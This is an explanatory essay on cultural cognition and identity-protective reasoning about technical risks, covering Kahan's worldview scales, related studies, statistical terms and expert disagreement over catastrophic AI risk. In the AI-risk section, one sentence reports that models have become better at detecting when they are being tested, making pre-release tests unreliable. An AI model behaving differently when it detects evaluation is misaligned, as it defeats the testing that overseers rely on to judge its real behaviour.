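# Cultural Cognition and Identity-Protective Reasoning About Technical Risks

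## Who should judge technical risks: the background

Cultural cognition is people's tendency to form beliefs about risks and related facts that fit the values of their groups. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea with psychologists and other legal scholars to explain why Americans disagree so persistently about dangers such as climate change, nuclear power and privately owned guns. The subject belongs mainly to the psychology of risk, but it also matters to political theory, because anyone who wants the general public, or the best informed part of it, to decide what to do about a danger is assuming something about how knowledge affects judgment.

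The research tries to explain why people who know more science agree more with one another about many technical risks but less about a few, where the gap between opposed groups is widest among the best informed. Those few are familiar because they are often in the news. Kahan (2015), in *What is the “science of science communication”?*, contrasts them with a far longer list of risks that hardly divide the public, such as artificial sweeteners, medical X-rays and the magnetic fields around power lines. An explanation has to account for both kinds of risk. If people disagreed simply because science is too hard for most of them, they ought to disagree about X-rays too.

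### Technical risks and the public

A technical risk is a possible harm whose likelihood or size people cannot judge from everyday experience, so someone has to estimate it from scientific or engineering evidence. Anyone can see that an icy pavement is slippery, but almost none of the voters who have opinions about nuclear waste could check whether it will stay sealed in deep rock, so they rely on others. Similarly, a patient who wrongly believes that antibiotics kill viruses may come to no harm, because she takes what her doctor prescribes. Kahan argues that people get by mostly through this skill of working out who knows what, and that they do this best among people like themselves, whom they find easier to understand.

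A democracy cannot keep the public out of such questions. Voters choose the politicians who write safety rules, and some measures, such as vaccination, fail unless ordinary people cooperate. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that people who have the facts wrong will choose badly even by their own values. A voter who cares only about reducing crime, for example, needs to know whether a ban on concealed handguns would raise or lower it. They also note that science seldom dictates a policy, since people who accept the same facts may still weigh safety, cost and liberty differently.

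In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare a forecaster who gives odds on a horse race with one whose estimate leads a government to act. The racing forecaster need not explain the odds, but an official who restricts what people may do because of a risk estimate must be able to justify that estimate to the people the restriction burdens.

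### Why catastrophic AI risk is hard for anyone to judge

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes death or loss of human control on a very large scale. For this risk, even specialists lack most of what they normally use to estimate a danger.

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash by counting past crashes among similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of comparable cases a reference class. No AI has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, so there are no past cases to count, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, have no bearing on whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Freitas Groff (2023) nevertheless used such comparisons in *AI Reference Classes*. Different ways of interpreting and combining them put the probability of human extinction through AI by 2070 anywhere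 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff takes this as a case for concern that does not rest on speculation. That is reasonable up to a point, but the highest estimate is more than a thousand times the lowest, and the result depends almost entirely on the choice of comparison.

Theory can sometimes help estimate the risk of an event that has never been observed. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often larger ones should occur. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there is no such physical system to model for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on how companies and governments behave.

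Feedback is missing as well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an experienced person's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had studied the successes of people such as firefighters. To their surprise, they agreed that the surroundings must be regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen, and that the person must have had enough practice to learn those signs. A fire commander sees many burning buildings and soon finds out which ones collapse. People who forecast political events far into the future have no such regularity to learn from, and their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Kahneman and Klein add that most professionals are expert in some of their tasks and not in others. An AI researcher learns quickly whether a new training method improves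 a model, but has had no feedback on whether AI will escape human control.

A good record on ordinary forecasts may not show whether someone judges very rare dangers well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. The first always states the true probability of an event. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates very rare dangers, sometimes enormously. They estimate that if the two were compared by the Brier score, a common measure based on the squared distance between forecast and outcome, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of the first forecaster scoring better.

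In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The institute reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well on the 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Their records so far give no reason to prefer either estimate.

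Developers can get some evidence by testing AI systems before release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these tests do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, partly because models have become better at detecting when they are being tested. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench useless rules if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for firm evidence.

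Expert estimates differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. The disagreement extends to the wider field. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, draws on a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

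Experts' estimates also depend heavily on assumptions about the technology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated the chance that, before 2100, an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Disagreement on this scale makes "ask the experts" hard advice to follow, because the answer depends on which experts one asks, but it is not evidence that the danger is small.

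### Two explanations of the puzzle

The science comprehension thesis is the view that the public disagrees about risks because it knows too little science or reasons too hastily. Kahan and his colleagues named the thesis and reject it, but they drew its content from researchers who take it seriously. Its first claim is about ignorance. Someone who has never learned how carbon dioxide traps heat will struggle to follow the evidence on climate change, and people with a stake in the issue can easily mislead her. The second claim, about hasty reasoning, comes from the psychology of judgment.

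Psychologists distinguish two kinds of thinking. Fast thinking, or System 1, is automatic and almost effortless, as when one hears tiredness in a friend's voice. Slow thinking, or System 2, is deliberate and demands attention, as when one multiplies 17 by 24. Kahneman and Klein use a well-known problem to show how fast thinking can go wrong. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people first think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents, and many intelligent people miss it because they don't check their first answer. Both authors agree that fast thinking usually serves people well, but it is least trustworthy where a person has no relevant skill to draw on.

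Most people have no skill in assessing technical risks. According to this thesis, they overrate the danger of a terrorist attack because it is vivid and frightening, and underrate the danger of a slow rise in average temperature because it stirs little feeling. Slow thinking could correct both errors, but few people make the effort. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, explain how the thesis can also account for differences between groups. People who cannot assess the evidence need a shortcut, and an easy one is to adopt the view that prevails among people like themselves. If the thesis is right, people will rely on this shortcut less as they learn more.

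If the thesis is right, surveys should show that as science literacy (knowledge of basic scientific facts) and numeracy (the ability and disposition to use numbers correctly) rise, people's beliefs move towards those of scientists and opposed groups draw closer together. The thesis also suggests better teaching and clearer explanation as a remedy. Kahan, in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015), calls a version of it "very plausible" because it builds on important research into errors of judgment.

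The identity-protection thesis reverses this account. It starts from motivated reasoning, in which a wish to reach a particular conclusion, and not only a wish to be right, steers how people think. In identity-protective reasoning, people want to keep their beliefs in line with those of a group they depend on. In Kahan's work, these are mostly groups who share a view of how society should be organized. Kahan and colleagues give the example of a worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who tells his colleagues that climate change worries him. His opinion will not alter the climate, but he may well lose his friends at work over it. He therefore has a strong incentive, which he may not be aware of, to weigh the evidence as his group would like. More science literacy and numeracy would leave that incentive in place and make him better at finding support for the group's position and explaining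 away other evidence. Opposed groups should then stay divided, or become more divided, as these skills rise. This applies only when a belief has come to signal group membership, which happens to very few factual beliefs. On other questions, knowledge should help in the ordinary way.

### Epistocracy and epistemic democracy

Epistocracy is a system that gives more political power to people who know more. It could give extra votes to citizens who pass a test, or let a council of specialists veto certain laws. Epistemic democracy is the view that democratic procedures are justified at least partly because they tend to reach correct decisions. An epistemic democrat may also value equality and consent, but believes that voting and public debate are good ways of finding things out.

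If the science comprehension thesis is right, knowledge brings beliefs about risk closer to the truth, so epistocracy, which gives knowledgeable people more votes, should improve decisions about risk. Where the identity-protection thesis holds, the same reform gives more power to the people who argue most skilfully for their own side, and the outcome may depend on which side has more of them.

Epistemic democrats worry instead that voters' mistakes will not be independent. When they are independent, a large group of voters can judge better than most of its members, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But people who take their beliefs from a shared group make the same mistakes, and adding more voters does not cancel them out. This applies even to voters who know no science, because they can still know what their friends think.

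### Statistical terms

Much of the evidence on these theses comes from surveys and experiments, and researchers report it in a few standard terms.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1, where one quantity falls in perfect step as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to +1. For example, Kahan reports a correlation of 0.64 between American adults' party allegiance and how liberal or conservative they call themselves, two measures of much the same outlook. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation the two quantities have in common, which is 41% for a correlation of 0.64 and only 1% for 0.1. A correlation alone does not show what causes what.

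A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. Researchers compute it by squaring each value's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If the values follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. A person one standard deviation below the average is then at the 16th percentile and a person one above it is at the 84th, and researchers often use these two points to represent "low" and "high". In Kauk's comparison, the AI researchers' extinction estimates had an average of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. These estimates cannot follow a bell curve, because one standard deviation below the average would be a negative probability. A minority of very high answers raises both the average and the standard deviation.

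An interaction occurs when the effect of one thing depends on another. Suppose people in two towns, one upstream of a dam and one downstream, rate the dam's danger from 0 to 10, and half the people in each town know a lot about engineering.

| Average rating | Know little | Know much | Effect of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Downstream | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Gap between towns | 1 | 5 | +4 |

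With towns of equal size, the average rating is 5.5 among those who know little and 5.5 among those who know much, so the correlation between knowledge and perceived danger is zero. Yet knowledge goes with a lower rating upstream and a higher one downstream. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, 4 points. It equals the growth in polarization, which is the size of the gap between the average beliefs of opposed groups. Researchers would write the whole table as one equation:

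rating = 5 − 2*K* + *D* + 4(*K* × *D*)

Here *K* is 1 for people who know a lot and 0 for everyone else, and *D* is 1 for people downstream and 0 for people upstream. The last term, the interaction, should shrink the gap between the towns under the science comprehension thesis, and leave it unchanged or widen it under the identity-protection thesis. A widening gap would not establish why informed people diverge, since the engineers in the two towns may have read different reports.

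Researchers draw a probability sample by selecting people at random from the whole population, so that every adult has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The sample is nationally representative if it matches the country in traits such as age, sex, education and region, and researchers usually give extra weight to groups that responded less often. Many online surveys instead use volunteers, whom the survey firm matches to the census. Volunteers may follow politics more closely than other people of the same age and education, and matching on those traits does not correct for that.

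Random selection also lets researchers calculate how far off a result could be by chance alone. With 1,500 respondents, a percentage will fall within about 2.5 points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. For a subgroup a quarter that size, the margin doubles to about 5 points. Researchers need far more respondents to estimate an interaction precisely than to estimate a simple average, because an interaction involves comparing differences between such subgroups.

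## Cultural worldviews and how they are measured

To test whether people fit their beliefs about risk to those of their group, researchers need to know which group each person belongs to. Kahan classified people by cultural worldview, a measure he took from anthropology, rather than by which party they vote for. A cultural worldview is a person's preference about how society should be organized.

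### From anthropology to psychology

In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky published *Risk and Culture*. They argued that groups choose which dangers to fear in ways that support their way of life. A group that believes an act brings disaster has a reason to condemn anyone who does it. The ancient Israelites expected fever and blight if they broke God's commandments. Kahan suggests in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that a group with a similar outlook in Manhattan today might blame floods and fires on industry and excessive consumption.

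Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions, "grid" and "group". Grid is high where sex, age, family or office fixes what a person may do, and low where any role is open to anyone. Group is strong where people depend on one another for much of what they do, and weak where they fend for themselves. On this theory, individualists dismiss environmental dangers because admitting them would invite restrictions on business. Hierarchical people dismiss them too, because a claim that factories are poisoning a river implies that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians already blame commerce for unjust inequality, so they readily believe it is also dangerous.

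Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people hold these beliefs because the beliefs help sustain their group's way of life. But a benefit to the group does not explain how individuals come to hold a belief. Kahan and his collaborators, including the psychologist Paul Slovic, explained this through ordinary psychological processes, above all identity-protective reasoning.

Kahan also changed how worldviews were measured. Around 1990 Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, had built the first survey measures from questions in two polls of San Francisco and Oakland residents. He gave each outlook its own scale: hierarchy, egalitarianism, individualism and later fatalism. Other researchers often found that answers within a scale were only weakly correlated. People also often scored high on rival scales, such as hierarchy and egalitarianism, in which case the theory could not clearly predict what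 they would fear. Kahan replaced Dake's scales with two, each running between opposite outlooks, so that everyone has a single position on each. People may still hold conflicting views, but their scores no longer show this, because someone who agrees with statements at both ends lands in the middle, next to people with no strong views.

Kahan's version of the scheme has no fatalists. Douglas had placed them where grid is high and group is weak, as people who feel they can do little about any danger. Kahan puts hierarchical individualists there instead. His model is the Marlboro Man, the cowboy of the cigarette advertisements, who resents any outside interference with his ranch but expects his wife, children and hands to know their places. Kahan admits that he never understood why high grid and weak group should produce fatalism. The change matters more than he suggests, because he mostly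 contrasts hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians, and Douglas had fatalists in the first group's place.

### The two scales

Kahan's original questionnaire had 30 statements, but later studies often use 12, six for each scale. The supplement to *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) lists all 12. These five are examples.

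| Scale | Statement | Agreement counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy–egalitarianism | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." | Hierarchy |
| Hierarchy–egalitarianism | "Society as a whole has become too soft and feminine." | Hierarchy |
| Hierarchy–egalitarianism | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." | Egalitarianism |
| Individualism–communitarianism | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." | Individualism |
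| Individualism–communitarianism | "Sometimes government needs to make laws that keep people from hurting themselves." | Communitarianism |

Each worldview scale has six statements, three favouring each end. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from one to six. The researchers reverse the scores of the egalitarian and communitarian statements and then combine the six answers, so a tendency to agree with everything does not push a respondent's score towards either end.

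To check that six answers reflect one underlying attitude, researchers usually calculate Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the answers go together more closely. If *k* statements vary equally and have an average correlation of *r* with one another, then

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Kahan and colleagues report an alpha of 0.84 for hierarchy and 0.76 for individualism, which implies average correlations between items of about 0.47 and 0.35. Researchers commonly accept an alpha above 0.70. A high alpha shows that the answers are related, but not that the researchers have named the shared attitude correctly.

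Together, the two scales define four groups. In the 2012 survey, a hierarchical individualist was anyone in the top half of the sample on both scales, and an egalitarian communitarian was anyone in the bottom half on both. The labels are therefore relative to the sample, and many of the people they describe hold fairly moderate views. Kahan and colleagues predict a different set of fears for each group.

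| | Individualist | Communitarian |
|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchical** | Industry and technology: low risk. Restricting gun ownership: high risk. | Abortion procedures: high risk. Compulsory psychiatric treatment: low risk. |
| **Egalitarian** | Abortion procedures: low risk. Compulsory psychiatric treatment: high risk. | Industry and technology: high risk. Restricting gun ownership: low risk. |

The disputes are between groups at diagonally opposite corners of the grid. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagree about industry and guns, while hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists disagree about abortion and psychiatric treatment. In this scheme, no one is cautious or bold about every risk. A person who is unworried by factory smoke may think a gun ban dangerous because it would leave law-abiding people unable to defend themselves.

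### Three studies of who fears what

White men rate many risks lower than women and minorities do, a pattern researchers call the white male effect. In 2007, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues tested a cultural explanation on a nationally representative sample of 1,800 Americans. They reasoned that in a hierarchical way of life, men earn status in industry and government while women earn it mainly at home, so hierarchical men stand to lose the most status if the public decides that industry is harmful.

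The researchers combined concern about climate change, air pollution and nuclear power into one measure. Kahan reports that white respondents were less concerned than others even after the researchers controlled for income, education and political ideology, but that this difference disappeared once they also controlled for worldview. A hierarchical worldview was associated with a much larger drop in concern among men than among women. The difference between the sexes also disappeared when the researchers accounted for the extreme lack of concern among white hierarchical men. The pattern was similar for guns, which in the United States are associated with the male roles of protector and provider.

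So most white men are not unusually fearless, and one group of them accounts for the average. The study is weaker evidence about why, because most statements on the hierarchy scale concern race or sex, so controlling for hierarchy already removes much of the difference in outlook between white men and other people.

A survey like this also cannot show whether worldviews shape how people interpret new evidence. To test that, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues studied opinions in 2009 about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. About 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it, so few had an opinion to defend. The researchers gave some of their roughly 1,850 participants balanced information about its risks and benefits, gave the others none, and asked everyone whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

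| Estimated share who thought the benefits greater | No information | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 61% | 86% |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 61% | 23% |

These are estimates from a statistical model, not raw counts, but the effect is very large. The same paragraphs produced a gap of 63 percentage points where there had been none. However, participants with no opinion about nanotechnology did have opinions about industry and earlier inventions. Someone who thinks past warnings were usually sound could take the new ones seriously without thinking about her group.

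The experiment also suggested that when a poll finds informed people the least worried about a technology, the reason may be only that less worried people chose to become informed. In earlier polls, people who already knew about nanotechnology tended to like it, and some observers had concluded that the public would warm to it as word spread. But the participants who knew about it also saw less danger than others in nuclear power, genetically modified food, mad cow disease, guns and the internet. Learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused all that, so people who were already relaxed about such dangers had probably gone looking for news of it. Hierarchical individualists were especially likely to claim that they knew about it.

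People who cannot assess a technical risk themselves can ask what the experts think. In 2011 Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman examined how people decide who the experts are. Participants imagined that a friend was about to buy a book on climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns and wanted to know whether its author was a "knowledgeable and trustworthy expert". Every author had a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government. For each author, only the passage from the book varied. For example, some participants read a passage in which a nuclear engineer named Oliver Roberts explained that deep rock can hold radioactive waste safely, while others read one in which he warned that nobody can guarantee this.

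Participants were far more likely to accept the author as an expert when his position suited their worldview. In a companion survey of a large representative sample, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians also disagreed about what most scientists believe. Each side misjudged the National Academy's published position whenever it conflicted with their worldview, so neither side thinks of itself as defying science.

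It is sometimes reasonable to doubt an expert because of their conclusion. Anyone who knows that the earth is round should think less of a geographer who denies it. But if people on both sides of a dispute recognize only the scientists who agree with them as experts, advice to trust the experts will not bring the two sides to agree.

Researchers dispute how far this filtering blocks a plain statement of scientific agreement. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, challenge the prediction that telling the public about a scientific consensus will only divide it further. Van der Linden, Maibach and Cook (2017), in *Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma*, cite laboratory and field studies in which such messages helped to offset the influence of worldviews. The Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Publications* for 2026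 include a field experiment in which consensus messages shifted beliefs about climate change. These results are compatible with the experiment with the book authors, because one professor with an unwelcome opinion is easier to dismiss than nearly all the scientists in a field.

### Do worldviews add anything to party and ideology?

Many of the statements about equality and government sound like ordinary left–right politics, and the scores overlap with it. In the 2012 survey, hierarchy correlated at 0.48 with Republican allegiance, and individualism at 0.23. The correlations with conservative ideology were almost the same.

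Kahan and colleagues compared how well political measures and worldview scales predicted concern about climate change. Party and ideology together accounted for 24% of the variation among respondents, the two worldview scales for 31%, and all four measures for 35%. Adding the worldview scales to the political measures thus explained another 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the reverse. Either pair alone could account for the remaining 20 points, more than half of the 35% explained.

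The worldview scales did better, but they used twelve questions, while the political measures used only two. Several questions usually measure an attitude more precisely than one, so a longer political questionnaire might have narrowed the gap.

The second scale should be most useful for distinguishing hierarchical communitarians from egalitarian individualists. If the two scales are uncorrelated, as Kahan designed them to be, someone one standard deviation towards both hierarchy and individualism should be 0.48 + 0.23 = 0.71 standard deviations more Republican than average. Someone equally far towards egalitarianism and communitarianism should be 0.71 standard deviations more Democratic, a difference of 1.42. Between hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists, the difference is only 2 × (0.48 − 0.23) = 0.50. Party is therefore a fair proxy for worldview in disputes about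 industry or guns, but a poor one in a dispute about compulsory psychiatric treatment.

In a 2011 post for the Cultural Cognition Project, his research group at Yale, Kahan treats worldviews, party, religion and region as signs of one hidden disposition. He does not claim that culture is the real cause and ideology only a reflection of it, and he prefers his own scales only where they are more useful. He calls it "statistically mindless" to set such signs against each other in one analysis, since what they share is what matters. That position is reasonable, but the comparison in the 2012 supplement is an analysis of that kind. In a gun-control experiment published in 2017, Kahan and colleagues used party and ideology instead, so that other researchers could compare results more easily. They add that the worldview scales gave the same pattern, but more strongly.

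### Do the scales already contain what they are meant to explain?

One objection to cultural cognition, a theory the psychologist Sander van der Linden critiqued in 2015, is that its measurement is circular. For example, a survey might find that people who think the government interferes too much also see little danger in industrial pollution. If they deny the danger because they dislike regulation, the researcher may have measured the same attitude twice while treating the first measurement as a worldview.

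The objection is stronger for some risks than for others. One statement on the individualism scale reads, "It's not the government's business to try to protect people from themselves." This is close to an opinion on compulsory psychiatric treatment, so it unsurprisingly predicts one. The objection is weaker for climate change, because neither scale mentions the climate and a dislike of regulation implies nothing about whether the planet is warming. The theory is meant to explain why attitudes to regulation and beliefs about warming are nonetheless related. Dake's older scales were more open to the objection, since one of his egalitarian statements was a complaint about technological growth and another was about the misuse of scientific knowledge.

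Kahan outlined an answer in a 2011 post, four years before the critique. In his view, survey answers are indicators of an underlying disposition, much as a cough and a high temperature are signs of an infection. The disposition produces both the answers and the beliefs about risk, so he does not think that agreeing with a statement about government causes anyone to believe anything about risk. This avoids the charge that one attitude is supposed to cause another just like it. But a correlation between two signs of the same disposition cannot show how that disposition works, or whether a wish to stay in good standing with a group has anything to do with it.

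The nanotechnology experiment is better evidence because its result cannot be explained only by overlap between the worldview statements and the question about nanotechnology. Any overlap was present in both conditions, but hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians gave different answers only after reading the information. The text may still have reminded participants of regulation and so led them to apply their existing views on government.

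### How much do worldviews explain, and where?

The 31% for climate change is unusually high. Xue, Hine and colleagues (2014) statistically combined 67 results from 15,660 respondents in a meta-analysis, *Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions*.

| Outlook | Correlation with perceived environmental risk | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | 0.25 | 6% |
| Hierarchy | −0.18 | 3% |
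| Individualism | −0.17 | 3% |
| Fatalism | 0.03 (not significant) | under 1% |

The first three correlations are in the direction Douglas and Wildavsky expected, but Xue and colleagues call the effects "quite modest". In a larger set of 129 results, the effects varied with the hazard, the scale and the country.

Poor measurement may partly explain why the correlations are weak. Random error in the measures pulls the observed correlation towards zero; it equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a worldview scale had a reliability of 0.5 and the risk questions had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.25. But even a correlation of 0.40 would leave 84% of the variation unexplained. Americans with different worldviews disagree sharply about a few famous risks, but worldviews are much less useful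 for predicting how people see environmental dangers in general.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Truth over identity?* (2022) applied the theory to climate change, using survey data from 44,378 people in 21 European countries, Russia and Israel, and found that it replicated only weakly. In Australia, by contrast, researchers needed only small wording changes to make the twelve statements work, and Kahan concluded in a post for the Cultural Cognition Project that Australians were at least as divided over climate change as Americans. In *Cultural worldviews and climate change*, Xue, Hine and colleagues gave both Dake's and Kahan's statements to 515 Beijing residents, and the answers formed four dimensions, not the two in Kahan's scheme. Dake's statements may have contributed to this, because he wrote them to measure four separate outlooks.

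Douglas told Kahan that his scales had an "American feel", especially in their picture of hierarchy, which owes much to the history of racial division in the United States. Kahan accepts this. He sees no reason why a Swede or a Brazilian should interpret a complaint about welfare cheats as an American would, and he recommends that researchers write new statements for each society. Researchers who did this for Britain interviewed people about how they understood each statement. According to *Development and Validation of Novel Scales to Measure Cultural Worldviews*, they reworded 53 statements and dropped 17 at that stage, then kept 24 for hierarchy and 12 for individualism after a trial with 190 people.

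Rewording the statements is sensible, but it also lets researchers explain away results that contradict the theory. If a scale does not predict fear of industry in some country, they can conclude that they chose the wrong statements. The test is fair only if they choose the statements before they look at what people fear, as the British team could do by relying on interviews and on how consistent the answers were with one another.

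## What the climate and nuclear survey found

Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults in January 2010 to test the science comprehension thesis, and published the results in 2012. Contrary to the thesis, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians who scored high on science literacy and numeracy disagreed more about the risks of climate change and nuclear power than those who scored low.

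### What the respondents answered

The respondents came from a pool of about 50,000 adults whom the polling firm Knowledge Networks had recruited for online research. Their average age was 47, and the typical respondent had some college education. They rated how much risk climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity, from 0 for no risk to 10 for extreme risk, and did the same for nuclear power. The average rating was 5.7 for climate change and 6.1 for nuclear power.

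Eight questions tested science literacy, none of them about the climate. Most were easy. For example, 86% of respondents knew that the centre of the Earth is very hot, and 68% knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses. Only 45% knew that the Earth goes round the Sun and takes a year to do it.

The survey measured numeracy with fourteen word problems, some much harder than others. While 88% of respondents got the bat-and-ball problem wrong, even fewer solved a problem about breast cancer screening, which only 3% answered correctly. In that problem, 10 of 100 women have a tumour. The test detects 9 of them but also wrongly flags 9 of the 90 healthy women. Respondents had to work out how likely it is that a friend who tests positive has a tumour. The answer is 50%, because 9 of the 18 women who test positive have one.

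The researchers added the scores from the two tests together because people who did well on one tended to do well on the other. Numeracy counts for more in the combined score than science knowledge because it makes up 14 of the 22 questions.

Hierarchical individualists scored slightly higher on average than egalitarian communitarians in both science literacy (6.3 against 6.0) and numeracy (8.0 against 7.5). Knowing less general science therefore does not explain why they worry less about the climate.

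### Climate change

Across the whole sample, concern about climate change correlated at −0.05 with science literacy and at −0.09 with numeracy. The science comprehension thesis predicts positive correlations, but these were slightly negative, and each test score accounted for less than 1% of the variation in concern. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan explained to a reporter that people who were less worried about the climate answered an average of 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly, compared with 12.3 for people who were more worried.

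A correlation near zero can conceal opposite trends, as in the example of the two towns and the dam. Concern rose with the combined score among egalitarian communitarians (correlation 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (correlation −0.12). Both trends are weak, but the groups' average risk ratings were far apart, at 7.4 for egalitarian communitarians and 3.15 for hierarchical individualists.

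Readers can work out how much the gap grows from the regression that Kahan and colleagues give in their supplement:

concern = −0.04*S* − 0.46*H* − 0.30*I* − 0.05(*H* × *S*) − 0.02(*I* × *S*)

*S* is the combined score for science literacy and numeracy, *H* is hierarchy and *I* is individualism. Concern and *S* are in standard deviations from the average. The calculation works only if *H* and *I* are in the same units, and another result in the supplement confirms that they are. In a simpler regression, the coefficients are −0.47 for hierarchy and −0.30 for individualism. The researchers report a gap of 1.54 between people one standard deviation above average on both scales and people one standard deviation below average on both. This equals 2 × (0.47 + 0.30), so each coefficient gives the effect of one standard deviation.

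A hierarchical individualist who is one standard deviation above average on both worldview scales and one below average in science literacy and numeracy has *H* and *I* equal to 1 and *S* equal to −1. Predicted concern is therefore 0.04 − 0.46 − 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.02 = −0.65. For an egalitarian communitarian, *H* and *I* are both −1. Predicted concern for the four combinations of worldview and *S* is as follows.

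| Predicted concern about climate change | Low score (*S* = −1) | High score (*S* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarian | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Hierarchical individualist | −0.65 | −0.87 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 1.38 | 1.66 |
| Gap in points on the 0–10 scale | 4.7 | 5.6 |

The last row uses a standard deviation of 3.4 points for concern. The gap between the two groups grows by nearly a point, and almost four fifths of that growth comes from hierarchical individualists, whose predicted rating drops from about 3.5 to 2.7. The rating for egalitarian communitarians barely changes, perhaps because it is already above 8 and has little room to rise.

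The gap between worldviews is already 4.7 points among people with low science literacy and numeracy scores. They are almost as divided as people with high scores, so science literacy and numeracy cannot be the main source of the division.

### Nuclear power

The regression for nuclear power has the same form but different coefficients:

concern = −0.28*S* − 0.23*H* − 0.11*I* − 0.04(*H* × *S*) − 0.05(*I* × *S*)

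| Predicted concern about nuclear power | Low score (*S* = −1) | High score (*S* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarian | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Hierarchical individualist | 0.03 | −0.71 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Gap in points on the 0–10 scale | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The gap over nuclear power also widens as scores rise, and by a larger proportion than for climate change, but here both groups become less worried. Worry falls from about 7.7 to 6.6 among egalitarian communitarians and from about 6.2 to 4.0 among hierarchical individualists. High-scoring egalitarian communitarians are only slightly more worried than low-scoring hierarchical individualists.

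As knowledge increases, concern about climate change falls in one group and holds steady or rises a little in the other, so the two diverge. Concern about nuclear power falls in both groups, but at different rates. Someone who thinks people generally exaggerate the danger of nuclear power could argue that knowledge is correcting this mistake in both groups, and that worldview only affects the size of the correction. This would support the science comprehension thesis's claim that knowledge brings people closer to the evidence, but contradict its claim that knowledge brings the two groups closer together.

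The science literacy and numeracy score alone explains 9% of the variation in concern about nuclear power, compared with about 1% for climate change, even though both risks are technical and politically disputed.

### How strong the evidence is

The interaction between worldview and knowledge is small. For climate change, adding the interaction terms raises the share of variation explained from 0.30 to 0.31, but rounding exaggerates the increase. Based on the published test statistics, the increase is about 0.003, roughly a hundredth of what the worldview scales contribute. For nuclear power, it is about 0.004.

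An effect that explains so little can still add a point to the gap because the calculation compares people who are unusual on both scales. If the scales are uncorrelated and follow bell curves, only about one person in 40 is at least one standard deviation towards both hierarchy and individualism. Polarization does increase with knowledge, but only slightly for most Americans.

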